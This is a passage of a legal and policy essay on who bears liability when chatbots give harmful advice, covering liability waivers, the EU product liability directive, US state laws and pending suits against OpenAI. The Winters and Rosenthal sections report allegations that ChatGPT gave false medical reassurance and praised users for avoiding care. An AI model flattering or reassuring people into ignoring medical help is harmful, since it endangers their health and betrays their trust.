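Firms usually put waivers of liability in their terms of use. Few people read those terms, but a valid waiver would defeat the warfarin patient's claim no matter how careless the pharmacy had been.

### What users agree to

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that consumers in the European Union had to accept in November 2025 to use ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini or Le Chat. None of the six providers accepted liability for outputs or promised accuracy, even to paying customers. All six made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, and liable if someone else complained about an output.

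Many of those rules concern copyright or harmful content, so they don't necessarily make users bear the losses from factual errors. The disclaimers of accuracy come closer to doing that. Pandit and colleagues object that users can't control what a model writes and can only change the question and try again. This is a strong objection to making users liable for outputs, but a weaker one to asking them to check an answer before acting on it.

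*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. Some of the documents also govern general chatbots. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also require users to indemnify them, which means covering the firm's losses from certain claims. Treude found that the products rarely show users these obligations.

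If the pharmacy's terms included a broad indemnity, it could in theory ask the daughter who typed the question to cover the compensation it owed her father, but a court would be very unlikely to enforce that against a consumer. Indemnities matter more between companies. OpenAI promises some business customers protection against claims over outputs, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A pharmacy that had switched off a filter might therefore have to pay the full cost of a claim itself.

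### Where waivers fail

Britain has the simplest rule for physical injuries. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't use a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now applies the same ban to dealings with consumers. Under that act, a person doesn't accept the risk merely by agreeing to such a term or knowing about it. The pharmacy's waiver would therefore not block the man's claim for his bleeding stomach.

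For other losses, the 1977 Act asked whether the exclusion was reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a woman of modest means applied for a mortgage and paid about £37 for a surveyor to value the house. The surveyor reported that it needed no essential repairs. He had noticed that the chimney breasts below were gone, but hadn't checked whether anything still supported the chimneys. About 18 months after she bought the house, one of them crashed through the roof. The paperwork had disclaimed all responsibility for the valuation.

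The House of Lords held that the surveyor owed her a duty and that the disclaimer was unreasonable. The Act required courts to ask whether a duty would have existed without the notice, so a firm could no longer escape the Act by arguing, as the bank did in *Hedley Byrne*, that its notice had prevented a duty from arising. Lord Griffiths considered the parties' bargaining power, whether it was practical for her to get other advice, how difficult the task was, and who could better bear the loss or insure against it.

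Consumers now rely on the 2015 Act's fairness test instead, but these questions are still useful. Someone who paid a penalty because a chatbot gave the wrong tax deadline could not negotiate the terms, and the provider could spread the cost across millions of users. But the provider would have a better argument than Mrs. Smith's surveyor did, because the user could have checked the deadline on the government's website in a minute for free, whereas a second survey would have been a real expense for her.

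US states differ on what liability a contract can exclude. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required a patient to sign a release from liability for negligence before admitting him. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the release because it affected the public interest. The court looked for features such as a business suitable for public regulation, an important service open to anyone, a standard contract that customers couldn't negotiate, and a customer under the business's control. A release didn't need all of these features to be invalid.

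A pharmacy that advises customers about their medicines has most of these features, though the man at home was hardly under its control. A general chatbot is a harder case, because many people rely on one for health advice but can also choose among several or use none. California courts have often enforced releases signed by people joining gyms or taking part in sports, and a provider would argue that its chatbot is similarly optional. Even a valid release wouldn't cover gross negligence in California, and Virginia courts don't enforce advance releases for personal injury at all. If the chatbot counts as a product, the Restatement (Third) of Torts doesn't allow a waiver to block a consumer's claim for physical injury. The terms could still force the claim into private arbitration, because US courts usually enforce clauses that require it.

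None of these terms would bind the father who took the tablets on his daughter's advice, since he never agreed to them.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces the 1985 rules under which the reader in *Krone* lost her claim over advice about horseradish. It treats software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was careful, and no contract term or national law can exclude or limit that liability toward the injured person.

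The directive covers products that firms place on the EU market from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date one day earlier. Older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Where no other safety rule defines substantial modification, it means a change that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee and that increases or alters the danger. A chatbot launched in 2024 has probably had several new models since. Courts will have to decide whether each was a new product, a substantial modification or just an update.

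The man on warfarin could sue both firms. The pharmacy counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the chatbot, and the AI company is liable if its model was a defective component. The AI company would have a defense if the fault lay in how the pharmacy had designed the service. If both are liable, he can recover the full amount from either.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as Jake Moffatt's airfare or the tax penalty.

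### Whether a wrong answer is a defect

The directive's preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A chatbot's provider could argue that the false "yes" is also information, like the newspaper's advice about horseradish.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) gives the most detailed response. It distinguishes information that an AI system merely displays from information that the system's own functions produce. In its examples, a man with a skin disease follows a recipe for a horseradish poultice that should stay on for eight minutes.

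- If the system shows him another user's post with a typo, "eight hours", the provider isn't liable, because the system only displayed the text.
- If the system writes the recipe itself from several sources and gets the time wrong, the provider is liable for a defective product.
- If the system picks out the one bad recipe because its training taught it to prefer long treatments, the error again comes from how the system works.

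By this reasoning, a pharmacy chatbot might be protected if it quoted a leaflet word for word, but not if it composed the "yes" itself. The distinction seems sensible, because a firm can test and improve how its system composes answers. It's harder to apply when a chatbot quotes an accurate leaflet but leaves out the page about blood thinners. The third example suggests that choosing the wrong passage can also be a defect.

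The European Law Institute suggests distinguishing software from services by asking who is using the software. Under that test, a customer who types questions into a chatbot is using a product. If a pharmacist consults the same system and then advises the customer, the customer is getting a service, which the directive doesn't cover, though the AI company could still be liable for the software. The Institute calls its views on this distinction tentative, and the EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on it.

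Even if the answer comes from a product, a single error doesn't prove a defect. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the firm presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and the needs of the intended users. Some errors seem unavoidable in software, so the public may not be entitled to expect a perfect chatbot. But people could reasonably expect a pharmacy's chatbot to recognize one of the best-known drug interactions.

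### Warnings and evidence under the directive

The directive's preamble also states that warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". This seems to defeat the argument that a line such as "This assistant can make mistakes" makes up for the false "yes".

Warnings can still matter, because labels and instructions are part of how a firm presents its product. If the chatbot told everyone that it couldn't check for drug interactions, and then declined to answer questions about them, the public would have less reason to expect such a check. The European Law Institute accepts that the directive doesn't entirely settle the role of warnings. A firm can also owe less compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by ignoring a clear instruction to call a pharmacist.

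The man still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once he shows that his claim is plausible, perhaps with a screenshot and his hospital records, the court can order the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its error tests. The court can also require the pharmacy to present them in an understandable form. The disclosure order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

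The court must presume that the chatbot was defective in any of these situations:

- The pharmacy doesn't disclose the evidence.
- The chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

A court might also presume a defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is difficult. The pharmacy can rebut any of these presumptions.

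Causation may still be a problem, because the user took the tablets himself. The European Law Institute notes that claims are harder when the output only prompted a person to make a harmful decision. That should be a smaller obstacle when the person asked for advice about exactly that decision.

### National laws and the missing rules on fault

EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by December 9. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian app developer, reports in the blog post *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament passed its act on October 8 and published it on October 27. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until November 12, but the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

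The delay could matter to someone injured in Austria. A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian court would have to interpret the old law in line with the new rules as far as possible. If that didn't provide a remedy, the injured person might have to seek compensation from the state.

The directive leaves negligence claims to national law. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to get evidence and prove fault in those claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 podcast interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. Later that month, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

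### State laws that prescribe precautions

The EU directive mostly lets firms decide how to make a product safe, but several US states have required particular precautions. California's AB 3030 took effect on January 1, 2025, and its SB 243, AB 489 and AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026.

| California law | What it requires or forbids | Would it cover the pharmacy's chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Safeguards for companion chatbots, mainly about suicide and children | Probably not, because it exempts bots used only for customer service |
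| AB 489 | An AI system must not imply that its health advice comes from a licensed human | Yes |
| AB 316 | A defendant can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Yes |
| AB 3030 | Clinics must label AI-written messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human | Probably not, because it applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices |

SB 243 is the most detailed of these statutes. If a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI. The operator must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. When it knows that a user is a child, it must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can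 sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention.

AB 489 is closer to the warfarin case, but it regulates who the adviser appears to be, not whether the advice is accurate. A chatbot called "Dr. Rick" could violate the law even if its answers were correct, and the law does not prohibit a clearly labeled chatbot from recommending a fatal dose. Professional licensing boards can enforce it.

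AB 316 would stop a firm from arguing, as Air Canada and Aesthetify did, that its chatbot had acted on its own. The pharmacy could still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the injury, or that the man was partly to blame.

Other states have focused on mental health. In 2025, Illinois and Nevada passed laws restricting AI therapy, with penalties of up to $10,000 and $15,000 per violation, respectively. New York's Senate Bill 7263, as introduced that year, was much broader. It would have made a chatbot's owner liable for any substantive advice that only a licensed professional could lawfully give, even if the chatbot had told users they were talking to a machine. Because the bill covered pharmacy as well as medicine, it would have protected the man from the false "yes", but it might also have led firms to block the correct "no", since a pharmacist's license covers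 both answers.

### Proposals in Congress

*It's Time for Accountability* (November 30, 2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children. It calls on Congress to impose a duty of care, which would protect only minors, and to require safety tests with published results.

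Other proposals are broader. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers over unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft that circulated in March 2026, would give developers a duty to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. The European Law Institute listed both as pending in June. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when its current session ends, will lapse.

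A federal duty would remove much of the uncertainty left by *Winter* and *Garcia*, because courts would no longer have to decide whether a chatbot is more like a book or a doctor. They would still have to decide what reasonable care required. Another Senate bill, the GUARD Act, tried to answer part of that question. As introduced in October 2025, it would have required chatbots to tell users, at the start of each conversation and regularly afterward, that they don't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The experiments give little reason to think such a general disclaimer would change what people do.

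### Breaking a safety rule and obeying one

If a firm breaks a safety statute, many US courts treat the violation as negligence in itself, while others treat it as raising a presumption of negligence or as evidence of it. The injured person must be someone the statute was meant to protect, and the injury must be of the kind it was meant to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner failed to provide the pens that the law required for transporting animals, and a storm washed a customer's sheep overboard. The customer lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading.

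This limit could matter under AB 489. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot had called itself a pharmacist. The man could argue that the ban exists to stop people from trusting unqualified health advice, as he did. He would still have to show that he wouldn't have taken the tablets if the chatbot had identified itself accurately.

In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor without a medical license had treated a woman who became paralyzed. New York's highest court held that the missing license didn't show that he had treated her carelessly. A New York statute later made unlicensed practice prima facie evidence of negligence if it caused the injury. Elsewhere, people who accuse ChatGPT of practicing medicine without a license may still have to prove that a careful adviser would have answered differently.

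Complying with a statute usually helps a firm's defense less than violating it would hurt. In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp.* (1980), a four-year-old girl suffered severe burns when her pajamas caught fire at a stove. The fabric had passed the federal flammability test, but Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, including $1 million in punitive damages. The test was a minimum standard, and the manufacturer had evidence that it was inadequate.

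Complying with AI rules does not necessarily satisfy a duty of care. A chatbot could comply with AB 489 by never claiming to be a pharmacist and still lack a check for drug interactions. SB 243 expressly leaves a firm's other legal duties in place. In Europe, compliance is a defense under the directive only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. The pharmacy could use that defense if a law had required it to display a particular false sentence about ibuprofen, but not merely because it had met every rule about labeling AI.

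### Whether compliance should be a safe harbor

Some firms and policy groups want a safe harbor, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it has taken specified precautions. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defense in injury cases if an approved private body had certified their models. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots gives suppliers a more limited defense if they file a detailed safety policy with the state and follow it.

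The best argument for a safe harbor is that an engineer can learn very little from the term "reasonable care" about what to build. The pharmacy can't know before a trial whether a jury will expect one check or five, and a small chain may respond by blocking every question about medicines. With a published list, it would know what to build and might keep answering. Protection could also reduce the fear Ramakrishnan describes, that measuring a system's errors mainly creates evidence for people suing the firm.

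But a list can be out of date before it takes effect. If lawmakers had written one in 2023, they might well have required a disclaimer under every answer, because that was the easiest precaution to specify. The pharmacy could then have displayed the disclaimer, skipped the database check and kept its protection. Firms also know more about their systems than legislators do, and may lobby for precautions they already take. Injured people would bear the losses that an omitted precaution would have prevented.

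Full protection from liability can be a blunt rule, as it was in Michigan. In 1995, the state largely barred injury suits against manufacturers of federally approved drugs. Until it repealed that protection in 2023, people there often couldn't bring claims that were available in other states.

Texas has a better model for product cases. Its courts presume that a manufacturer isn't liable if the product met a mandatory federal standard for the risk that caused the injury. The injured person can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. A similar rule for chatbots could require tests of how many dangerous answers get through, so that a firm couldn't gain protection just by posting a notice.

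Such a presumption should cover only the risks the tests examined. A pharmacy that passed a test on common drug interactions would have some protection against the warfarin claim, but none if its chatbot recommended an adult's dose for a child. The presumption should also end once the pharmacy learns of a specific error and has had time to fix it. Otherwise, the pharmacy could pass its annual test in January, receive the woman's report about her father in February, and keep giving the same answer until the next test.

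## Proving that the precautions were enough, or were not

A presumption like the one in Texas would favor the pharmacy at trial. Without one, the pharmacy and the man on warfarin have to argue from the evidence whether its precautions were enough. If a court has already held that the pharmacy owed him a duty of care, he still generally has to show that each disputed part of his claim is more likely true than not, so a jury that finds the evidence evenly balanced should rule for the pharmacy.

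### What each side has to show

The man needs to identify a better precaution that the pharmacy could have taken when he asked his question, and show that it would have prevented his bleed. Arguing that the chatbot should have been more careful isn't enough. He could argue that the pharmacy should have looked up ibuprofen and warfarin in an interactions database before the chatbot replied. An engineer could testify about whether this was practical at the time and what it would have cost.

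The engineer could also run the man's original question through the database and show the jury the result, but nobody can rerun the man's decision with a different warning on the screen. A claim about a missing check is therefore usually easier to prove than one about a missing warning.

The pharmacy has to show what it knew, tested and did before he asked. If it had tested 2,000 questions about medicines, found three dangerous answers and fixed them, a fourth that it missed looks like a mistake a careful firm can make. Tests that it ran only after his lawyer wrote would be weak evidence of its earlier care, as would tests of a different version of the model.

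Suppose the pharmacy adds the database check a week after he goes to the hospital. US courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove carelessness, because firms might delay repairs that could be used against them. If the pharmacy denies that the check was feasible, he can still use the repair to prove that it was. In California, *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) also let claimants use later repairs as evidence of a defect in strict product liability cases. The German court in Hamm likewise counted Aesthetify's quick fix against it.

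### Whether he would have heeded a better warning

If the man complains about a missing warning, he has to persuade the jury that he would have read it, understood it and not taken the ibuprofen. He will probably say so, but he has money at stake. Jurors may learn more from his usual behavior, such as whether he reads leaflets and keeps his appointments for blood tests. His question also helps him, since someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together is probably willing to accept a "no".

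Statistics about other people are an awkward substitute for evidence about the injured person. In the invented figures used to compare costs, a specific warning prevented 6 of 20 injuries. If that average were the only evidence, each of the 20 could show only a 30% chance that the warning would have prevented their injury. Because none could show that it more likely than not would have helped, all 20 would lose. If the warning had prevented 60% of the injuries, all 20 could win, even though 8 of them would have been injured anyway.

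Many US states help claimants with a **heeding presumption**. The court assumes that the injured person would have followed an adequate warning unless the firm offers evidence that he wouldn't have. The presumption grew out of a comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts that was meant to protect sellers. The comment lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it. Courts reasoned that the same assumption should help an injured person who got no adequate warning.

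The Texas Supreme Court adopted the presumption in *Technical Chemical Co. v. Jacobs* (1972) and said that evidence could rebut it, for example by showing that the user was illiterate, drunk or careless. New Jersey's highest court adopted it in *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), partly to give manufacturers a stronger reason to warn. California courts have not generally adopted it, so a claimant there usually has to prove that the missing warning was a substantial factor in the injury.

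The presumption is weaker when the user ignored a warning he received. *General Motors v. Saenz* (1993) concerned an overloaded truck that crashed after a tire blew out. The truck came with a warning against overloading, and the Texas Supreme Court refused to presume that a more prominent one would have worked. The pharmacy could argue that the man likewise ignored "Check important information", and that following it by calling a pharmacist would have saved him. He could reply that the notice never mentioned bleeding, so ignoring it is little evidence of how he would have reacted to a warning about his own two drugs. His argument seems stronger, because general disclaimers changed behavior so little in the experiments.

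Those experiments can help either side. The firm can cite them to show that a larger or blunter disclaimer wouldn't have changed what the man did. The man can cite them to show that the firm shouldn't have relied on a disclaimer and needed a database check that works whether or not anyone reads the screen. A firm can legally argue both that it warned people and that people ignore warnings, but a jury may notice that the second argument weakens the first.

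### Sharing the fault for a $100,000 loss

If the man would have ignored any warning, his failure-to-warn claim fails completely. If he carelessly ignored a decent warning but the false "yes" also contributed to his injury, the jury divides the fault between him and the pharmacy. The effect on his compensation depends on the state:

- Under **pure comparative negligence**, the court deducts his share of the fault, however large it is.
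- Under **modified comparative negligence**, it deducts his share but awards nothing once that share reaches a limit. The limit is 50% in some states and anything above 50% in others.
- Under **contributory negligence**, which survives in a few places such as Maryland and Virginia, any fault on his part bars the claim.

Suppose he has lost $100,000.

| His share of the fault | Pure comparative | Barred at 50% | Barred above 50% | Contributory |
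|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $99,000 | $99,000 | $99,000 | $0 |
| 40% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A jury should find a user much more at fault for ignoring "Don't take ibuprofen with your warfarin" than for ignoring "This assistant can make mistakes." In product liability cases, some states don't count a mere failure to discover a defect as fault. A user who didn't check a chatbot's answer could argue that he only failed to discover a defect.

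Other rules divide the loss between firms. Suppose the loss is $100,000, the man bears 10% of the fault, the AI company 20% and the pharmacy 70%, and the pharmacy has gone bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, the AI company pays only its $20,000 share. Under joint and several liability, the man can collect $90,000 from the AI company, which is the whole loss minus his own share.

Some states apply joint and several liability only to a firm that bears most of the fault. With a threshold of 51%, the AI company would again pay $20,000. If it bore 60% of the fault and the pharmacy 30%, it would have to pay the full $90,000. In a state with contributory negligence, the man would recover nothing from either firm, because 10% of the fault was his own.

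### How mock jurors divided the blame

Jurors may want to blame the chatbot itself, which can't be a defendant or pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment on where that blame goes, in which 199 US adults acted as jurors. Each participant read two of four scenarios, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The victim lost $100,000 in every scenario. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, its deployer and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI wasn't a legal person and couldn't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

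Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so in about 40% of answers about the manuscript, which the AI had memorized and repeated to strangers, but in fewer than 10% of answers about the weight-loss plan.

Three participants each started by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

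| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Shifted blame away from the deployer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

When the AI was removed from the list of parties at fault, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it (73%) moved some of its blame to a party other than the deployer. That is a mistake if the deployer should take over all of the AI's blame, but the count includes people who only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or the user received more blame than proportional scaling would have given them. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI distorts people's judgment, because the higher one assumes that the deployer is responsible for everything the AI does. Even the lower figure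 may include some people who simply changed their minds, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

The diet scenario is closest to this subject. A man with obesity asks a fit friend for a weight-loss plan. The friend gets one from an AI system, with a warning that anyone with a kidney condition should consult a doctor first. The friend gives the man both the plan and the warning, and suggests adding a weekly 24-hour fast. The man knows he has a kidney condition but doesn't see his doctor, and the fasting damages his kidneys.

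After the researchers removed the AI from the list, participants gave the victim 64.3% of the fault on average, although the scenario was written to imply about 50%. The friend and the deployer shared the other 35.7%. Most of that probably went to the friend, because 49 of the 54 participants in one group gave the deployer no fault. With these average shares, the victim would receive $35,700 under pure comparative negligence and nothing under the other rules.

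The result suggests that jurors judge someone harshly for ignoring a warning about a condition he knows he has, which looks encouraging for firms that give specific warnings. But the AI's plan was safe and the friend's advice caused the injury, so the result doesn't show that jurors would excuse a firm whose chatbot had recommended the fast.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people would adjust the shares to get the victim paid. Participants learned the legal rules and saw the resulting payments as they entered their percentages. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that the participant had learned about, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only rules without thresholds. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which raised the compensation from nothing to $51,000, but gave almost the same explanation as before. None of the four threshold rules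 had a clear effect by itself, though the combined results suggest a small shift in the victim's favor.

One proposal would make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. This would help the victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim.

Real trials could turn out differently. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they decided after reading a paragraph, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. 94 other people started the survey but didn't finish it, so those who did may have been more patient with instructions than most people.

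### *Winters v. OpenAI*

Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for his pulmonary embolism, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. The account here comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote. No court has decided whether it is true.

In October 2024, Winters asked ChatGPT why his thigh went numb, and it advised him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges such advice became rarer as their conversations grew longer and more personal. In June 2025, he had several dizzy spells, one so severe that he had to stop mid-sermon. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in his recliner. In July, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT assured him this was "not something dangerous". Hours later, he was in intensive care with large blood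 clots in both lungs. His doctors thought weeks of immobility had probably caused the clots.

His lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stopped ChatGPT from giving dangerous medical advice, since ChatGPT could already block requests for song lyrics or instructions for making poison. Those blocks show that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but not that it could reliably recognize a medical emergency, which is much harder than recognizing a request for lyrics. Their argument would be stronger if they showed that a simple rule, applied to his messages, would have told him to get medical care.

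Some of the remedies they request also seem poorly chosen. They want OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, which would have all the drawbacks of a blanket refusal. They also want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. Ending it without first telling the person to call 911 could make an emergency worse.

The warning claim has a similar problem. The complaint quotes a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and argues that a careful company would have prominently disclosed that its medical advice could be wrong and warned people not to substitute it for a professional's. Winters alleges that adequate warnings would have made him more skeptical. But the warning he proposes is still mostly a general disclaimer, and nobody has shown that a more prominent one would have changed what he did.

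OpenAI could also point out that he had already resisted better warnings from people he knew. In June, he told ChatGPT that members of his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital. If he ignored them, a jury might doubt that he would have followed a notice on a screen. He answers that ChatGPT talked him out of following their advice by praising his "incredibly brave" choice. He also alleges that he repeatedly asked whether it was certain he didn't need medical care. If the logs confirm this, they are good evidence that he would have gone to the hospital if ChatGPT had told him to, which supports his claim about the answers more than his claim about the notice.

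He also has to show that earlier care would have prevented the embolism. His doctors thought that smaller clots might have caused some of his symptoms in June, which suggests that a hospital could have found them. But emergency workers had examined him after the sermon and thought his condition was stable.

In his complaint, Winters also tries to shift the burden of proof to OpenAI. In California, a firm that breaks a safety statute may have to prove that it took reasonable care. Winters relies on the ban on practicing medicine without a license and on AB 489, which bars AI systems from implying that they have a medical license. But AB 489 took effect in January 2026, more than five months after his embolism, so OpenAI could hardly have broken it by then. The licensing claim avoids this timing problem, but, as in *Brown v. Shyne*, the lack of a license doesn't by itself show that the advice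 was careless.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. That response may help OpenAI argue that Winters shouldn't have relied on ChatGPT's answers, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT gave them.

The choice of law could matter a lot if a jury blames Winters for staying home. Under California's pure comparative negligence rule, which his lawyers presumably want, he could be 60% at fault and still recover 40% of his loss. Florida, where he lives, has barred most negligence claims by people more than 50% at fault since 2023.

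### The other pending suits

The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* says Winters's suit is reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. That is doubtful, because Sam Nelson's family sued two months earlier over what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) also calls medical advice.

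David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, has since sued over a mental health crisis that put him in the hospital last year. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The doctor's advice could hurt his case more than the churchgoers' advice hurts Winters's, because it came from a professional treating him. Like Winters, he will probably have to argue that ChatGPT's reassurance led him to ignore the advice he was given.

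State attorneys general are suing too. Florida's filed a *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General, 2026) on June 1, and those of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. The eight states filed separately, but their complaints have lawyers and long passages in common, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Texas also sued in October, alleging that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws with a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

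A state suing under a consumer protection law often doesn't have to prove that a particular person relied on a statement and was hurt. It can focus on whether the company misled the public about safety, so it may not have to address whether anyone would have heeded a better warning. A win for the states wouldn't prove that a wrong answer injured Winters or Rosenthal, though documents disclosed in the states' cases could help both men.

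As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled in any of these injury suits on whether OpenAI was negligent. The Superior Court of California's order bringing the San Francisco cases together was procedural. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits, over a 15-year-old's suicide and two users' psychosis, and it expects them to join the San Francisco cases. A growing number of people are suing over serious harm they blame on ChatGPT, but each still has to prove that ChatGPT caused it.

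### Records that a careful firm would keep

A firm has to create much of the evidence about its care before the injury. A dated test report will persuade more jurors than managers who testify from memory two years later that they took medicine questions seriously. The pharmacy would need at least these records, each of which could also help the man on warfarin.

| Record | What the pharmacy would write down | What could count against it |
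|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | The dangerous errors it expects, such as missed interactions with blood thinners, and the precaution for each | A known danger with no precaution next to it |
| Tests with ordinary users | What customers thought an answer meant and what they would do next | A misreading that staff noticed and didn't fix |
| Error and refusal rates | Separate figures for each subject, with the date and model version | A high error rate for rare drugs that nobody acted on |
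| Rejected precautions | What each would have cost and prevented, and why managers turned it down | A cheap check that they rejected without a good reason |
| Incident log | When each report arrived, what staff did and how soon | Three reports of the same false answer before the injury |

A claimant's expert will ask for the error rate on the riskiest subjects, such as rare drugs, so a single average across all subjects isn't enough. The firm should record refusals alongside errors, because it can lower its error rate by refusing more questions.

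Of the firm's records, lawyers are most likely to discourage the list of rejected precautions, since it shows that the firm knew of a risk and decided not to remove it. But a firm that can't explain its choices will struggle to show that they were reasonable. Suppose the pharmacy decided against blocking all medicine questions because its tests suggested that customers would turn to worse sources. A note written at the time would be much better evidence of this than an explanation from its lawyers after the man sued.

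Not keeping records wouldn't protect the pharmacy from a claim that it should have known about such a familiar interaction. Destroying them would be worse, because US courts require a firm to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it deliberately deletes the logs, a judge may let the jury assume that they would have hurt its case.

Keeping conversations also puts users' privacy at risk. In the April 2026 case of the woman who said that a ChatGPT user was stalking her, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She had a strong reason to want them, but the order shows that a user's private conversations can be given to their opponent in court. Hackers could also steal stored logs, and a pharmacy's logs would reveal who takes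 antidepressants or HIV drugs.

The pharmacy can reduce this privacy risk by removing names from the conversations it uses to measure errors and by deleting routine chats after a fixed period. It should keep full conversations longer only when someone has reported an error or an injury. But if it deletes everything after a day, it can't find the other customers who got the same false answer. The right period depends on how long people might keep acting on the advice. A month might be enough for a question about a sore back, but someone who asks about a medicine they take every day could follow a wrong answer for years.
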